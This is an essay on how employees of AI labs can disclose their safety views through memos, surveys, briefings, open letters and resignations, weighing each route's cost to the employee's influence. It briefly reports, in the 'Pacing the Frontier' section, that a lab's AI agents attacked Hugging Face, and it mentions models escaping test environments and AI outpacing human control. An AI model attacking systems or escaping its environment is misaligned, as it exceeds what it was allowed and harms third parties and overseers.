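Of these ways of speaking, an internal memo exposes an employee least. She can be very frank in it, since her colleagues may already know the test results that her contract stops her from showing outsiders. She usually risks losing little influence, and a well-argued memo may gain her some, though Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received a formal warning for his memo on security. Rivals learn nothing unless somebody leaks the memo. But it could speed up the race if her executives conclude from it that a competitor is about to overtake them, and it does not improve public understanding.

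An anonymous survey tells outsiders how common a view is without showing who holds it. An employee who answers risks almost none of her influence, unless the published results are so detailed that her manager can pick her out as, say, the only senior person on a team of five. The questions determine what rivals learn. In a comment on a joint letter in July 2026, one anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be advancing itself beyond human control in two years or four (recorded in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the letter's signatures and comments from the day it came out). Rivals could read those timelines even though the writer was anonymous. A survey that reported the same thing about hundreds of lab staff would probably impress a rival government more, so people who worry about a race might ask only about the danger.

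The wording of survey questions also matters. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how labs could agree to stop when tests find dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts. In it, 93% thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. People could agree with that whether they think such capabilities have already arrived or never expect them. Zvi recommends asking people whether they would ideally want a pause before asking how to achieve one. A survey of lab employees could do the same. Otherwise, some people who consider a pause impossible will answer that they don't want one.

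In a confidential briefing, an employee can give an official her own estimate and her reasons, and answer questions. William Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, draws distinctions in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that would help her prepare. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could do so. A trade secret is information that would help another organisation copy the system. Confidential information is much broader, covering anything nonpublic, including internal discussions. She can usually explain why she is worried without giving away a trade secret, though she may have to leave out what her colleagues said in a meeting.

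An employee who privately briefs a government official keeps her influence if her company never finds out or doesn't mind. Rival companies don't hear what she says, but the official's government may respond by racing to develop AI. The official also can't quote her, which makes it hard for him to convince anyone else. The anonymous Anthropic employee found that many politicians still suspect the claims about AI's capabilities are marketing. A private meeting gives the employee time to address that suspicion, but only with the people who attend.

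### Admitting that something is missing

An employee could tell an interviewer, "I don't give my odds of catastrophe in public, whatever they are, so please don't guess them from my tone." Listeners then know that she is withholding her odds, but not what they are. Neel Nanda did something like this in 2025 when he explained in an online discussion that he avoids some topics in interviews. She loses little influence this way, although a press office would dislike a headline about a safety researcher who admits to holding back. Rivals learn nothing from her refusal if she has always followed the same policy.

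A conditional statement discloses more. An employee might say, "I would prefer that all companies stopped, and I work here because they have not." An official who hears this learns that she is not comfortable with the race, despite her calm behaviour at work. She hasn't said how likely she thinks a catastrophe is or when she expects AGI, so rivals learn almost nothing they can use. She could lose influence if her colleagues react badly, and people at the labs disagree about whether they would.

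### Bagiński and Buteau's proposal

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau wanted this kind of statement to become normal. Their 2025 post, "Safety researchers should take a public stance", proposed three norms, each for a different group.

Lab employees who fear extinction and would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race should say so publicly. They don't have to call the race insane, and they can keep working at the lab. Employees with influence should press their company to let staff say such things without official retaliation, and should say publicly if they fail to persuade it. Everyone else who worries about extinction should praise people who join a lab and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of people who join and stay silent.

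Bagiński and Buteau's main argument was about common knowledge. They thought lab employees were like the hunters in a common game theory example, who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who isn't sure of the others will go after a rabbit, even if they would all prefer the stag. For lab employees, plan A was stopping the race and plan B was making it slightly safer from inside. An employee could sensibly pursue plan B while plan A was unavailable, but plan A would stay unavailable unless people said they wanted it. Bagiński and Buteau compared this to nuclear arms control, in which America remained willing to build more warheads but made clear that it wanted a better arrangement.

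They also thought silence was bad for the employee. A lab gradually shapes the people who work there, and someone who has never stated her view publicly may not notice that view changing. They suggested that anyone about to join should imagine having quit with regret, or having stopped pushing for change, and ask how surprising that would be. And if safety-minded people keep quiet, others who want a well-paid, interesting job can claim the same noble motives.

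Buteau added a dialogue based on conversations with friends at labs. He asks a friend to say publicly that he would prefer an international agreement, and the friend replies that he would lose too much face with his colleagues. Buteau finds this illogical, because an employee who asks his company to adopt a costly safety measure alone is asking it to fall behind, while one who wants the same rule for every company is being more loyal. The friend agrees with the logic but says that "the vibes are all wrong". His description of the difficulty seems fair. Colleagues may hear only that he wishes their work would stop, so a conditional statement probably reduces his influence more than it should.

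One commenter regarded the third norm as a threat because Buteau and Bagiński were telling other people to think badly of anyone who didn't comply, and "a threat by proxy is still a threat". The reply was that norms often work without threats, as when someone who takes all the pizza at a conference gets dirty looks and a bad reputation, and that nobody is owed the greatest possible respect. The commenter answered that the norm would be a threat to anyone who cared about that respect.

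"Threat" is a strong word for this norm, but the norm also mostly punishes the wrong people. Suppose that 100 safety researchers work at labs, 30 of them would prefer a ban, and 20 of those 30 keep quiet about it. If the 70 who don't want a ban also say nothing, an outsider who distrusts all 90 silent researchers will be wrong about 70 of them.

The norm could also encourage insincerity. A researcher who wants to be well thought of could escape suspicion by claiming to support a ban. One participant, who warned of pressure to overstate, compared this to public statements about social justice. Another thought that AI safety was "pretty far from that world". Buteau and Bagiński denied that they meant to force anyone to support something they didn't believe. Still, if a community praises one particular statement, some people will make it for the praise. It would be safer to praise any clear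 statement, including one that opposes a ban. The second participant suggested much the same, saying that what matters is whether employees feel able to state their honest views when they disagree with their employer.

### What lab employees said in reply

The post did get employees to state their views, which varied widely. The Anthropic employee who called a decades-long moratorium an improvement was about 70% confident of this, and much less confident if the moratorium didn't also cover improvements in hardware and algorithms. This employee would probably prefer to slow progress to between a fifth and a tenth of its present speed, with the option to pause, and wasn't campaigning for a moratorium in 2025. The employee still thought working on more capable models was worthwhile because it gave Anthropic more influence, but considered the resulting acceleration a downside.

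An OpenAI employee, apparently Leo Gao, wrote that racing to build superintelligence "before we know how to make it not kill everyone" seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Readers disagreed about how much he had said. One took the sentence to mean that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe yet, so the labs should not be racing and he would accept substantial sacrifices to stop them. Nanda thought the statement was much weaker, because someone who expected researchers to solve the problem in time could agree with it, and so could someone who opposed any government ban. A conditional statement can therefore understate the speaker's view if the condition is vague. Gao could have removed the doubt by saying whether he wanted the labs to stop now.

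Another participant, apparently also from OpenAI, opposed a ban or pause but supported Gao's right to speak his mind. A third OpenAI employee felt good about making models more capable and also opposed a pause, arguing that it would deprive people of AI's benefits and that computing power would build up in the meantime, so progress might leap ahead when the pause ended. But this employee would "happily support" banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

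One participant backed a "magically enforced" ban of ten years or more but found it hard to judge a real one, because so much would depend on the government enforcing it. Another thought a pause would probably be more useful later than now. These people were answering different questions. Someone who says only that they would prefer a halt may also doubt that governments could make it happen and think that campaigning for it now would be a mistake.

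### Posts in a personal capacity

A long post has room for all three. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in March 2026. He argues that safety research takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. AI systems may eventually do most of the research, but how long they have will still matter. When Carlsmith signed the July letter, his only comment was a link to this essay.

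An employee who posts like this can choose how much to disclose and give reasons for her estimate. She can also mention the danger whenever she mentions a date, which limits how much she encourages a race. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety testing platform at Meta, did this in a comment on the July letter. He expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and said that the means of controlling it weren't on track to be ready.

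Her influence is less well protected because hers is the only name on the post. She can say she speaks only for herself, as Samuel Marks did in September 2026, but newspapers will still mention her employer. The disclaimer helps most with colleagues, who can see that she hasn't claimed to represent them.

### "A Right to Warn"

A joint letter can attract more attention than any of its signers would alone, while making each of them less conspicuous. An early example is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), which 13 current and former lab employees signed in June. It came out shortly after reporters exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and Sam Altman said he was "embarrassed" by the threat to take back departing employees' shares, according to TechRepublic.

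The signers wanted AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would not use contracts or employees' shares to stop staff from criticising them over risk. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They would let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. And they would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risk after other routes had failed. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the things the signers feared were legal.

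The signatures show how exposed the signers felt. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones all signed anonymously. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current lab employee to give his name. The letter gave its signers little protection, because they were few and it criticised their employers. But it said explicitly that losing control of AI systems could result in human extinction.

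### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They said the world might need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

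On the first day, 533 of the signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, according to akrolsmir's copy. A few others worked at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. Just under a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously. The total number of signers reached 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter.

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed the letter by the first evening. Senior people signed at much higher rates. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

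Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter themselves. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

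This meant that signing carried very little risk. A manager at Anthropic could hardly resent an employee for agreeing with the chief executive, and journalists had plenty of better-known names to put in headlines. In the earlier inequality, each signer's loss of influence, d, was close to zero, so even a small benefit justified signing. Anyone who was still nervous could sign anonymously.

For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence that someone would speak up against their employer's wishes. Some people at Anthropic might even have signed to please their boss. Any such pressure can't have been strong, though, since about nine in ten employees there apparently hadn't signed by the first evening.

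Some signers hoped mainly to create common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs can all see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason. The letter served this purpose better than a private survey could have, because each signer could see who else had signed.

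### What the mild wording left out

Nate Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but not guaranteed. Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or more than 90%, and that engineers who disagreed similarly about a bridge's safety would close it immediately. He also thought "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers might think of models that escape from test environments, while some signers meant machines that could replace humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

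Zvi liked Soares's sentence better and agreed that the vagueness was deliberate. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures, and that its organisers had balanced saying more against getting more people to sign about as well as they could. He is probably right, but anyone who wanted a halt and signed the letter was signing a statement weaker than her own view.

Signers could add a comment to give their own views. Only 70 of the first 1,134 did, and some went much further than the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "an insane and suicidal thing to do" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Others were milder. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, didn't think the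 pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer at Google warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned slowdown to a panicked one.

Jacob Coxon also signed under his own name, without a comment, and six weeks later he resigned with his warning about extinction. He may have become more worried by then, but nobody reading the list in July could have told whether he agreed with Edwards-Appell or with Hadfield. Organisers of a future letter could reduce this problem by letting people tick extra sentences, such as "I would prefer that all companies stopped now", and publishing only the totals. Employees could then disclose their strongest views without putting their names to them, and the mild text would still attract everyone else.

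The letter understated what some of its signers believed, but news coverage made others sound more radical than they were. ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), announced a demand that the letter hadn't made. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

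The letter could have added to race pressure, since its signers wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. But those companies had already published more specific claims, and the signers also included a warning and a request for international cooperation. A rival government that read the whole letter would at least learn that many American researchers wanted a way for both sides to slow down.

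One reader of Zvi's post doubted that the employees' letter would achieve much. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but this one was aimed at Washington. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful because officials know they can't judge the subject themselves, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

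The letter's language spread. In early September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A week later, Amodei used the same phrase in the title of his essay. The lawmakers and Amodei also had the attack on Hugging Face in mind, so the earlier letter was not the only influence on them, but it had given people a way to talk about slowing down that did not sound like a demand to shut the labs.

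Some people will sign much stronger wording. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The list of signatories shows that the demand has respectable supporters, but an official can't tell from it how many people inside the labs agree.

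### Resigning and saying why

An employee who resigns publicly can state her full view, except for anything her contract still keeps confidential. Saunders (2024) told a Senate hearing that he had left OpenAI because he had "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. Listeners have more reason to believe someone who has given up a salary, and she no longer needs the company's permission to give interviews.

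An employee who resigns and speaks out gives up nearly all her influence inside the company, and she can do it only once. She may also add to race pressure if people remember that she saw something frighteningly powerful but forget that she wanted it to stop. She can reduce that risk by describing the danger and what she wants done about it, without saying how far ahead her old employer is.

She might also leave only if others do. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes a pledge in which researchers agree to step away from work on more capable AI for some months if enough of their peers at all the frontier labs pledge the same. If the pledge takes effect at 1,000 people and only 300 sign, they all keep their jobs and the race continues as before. Once 1,000 have signed, every lab loses staff at the same time, so no company gains much from its rivals' losses.

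A pledge to quit once enough others have signed could suit the Anthropic employee who said in 2025 that quitting would make sense if large fractions of people at other labs felt similarly. The organisers would have to keep the names secret until the pledge reached its threshold, because otherwise managers could see who was prepared to quit. They would also have to convince researchers at each lab that the pledges from the others were real.
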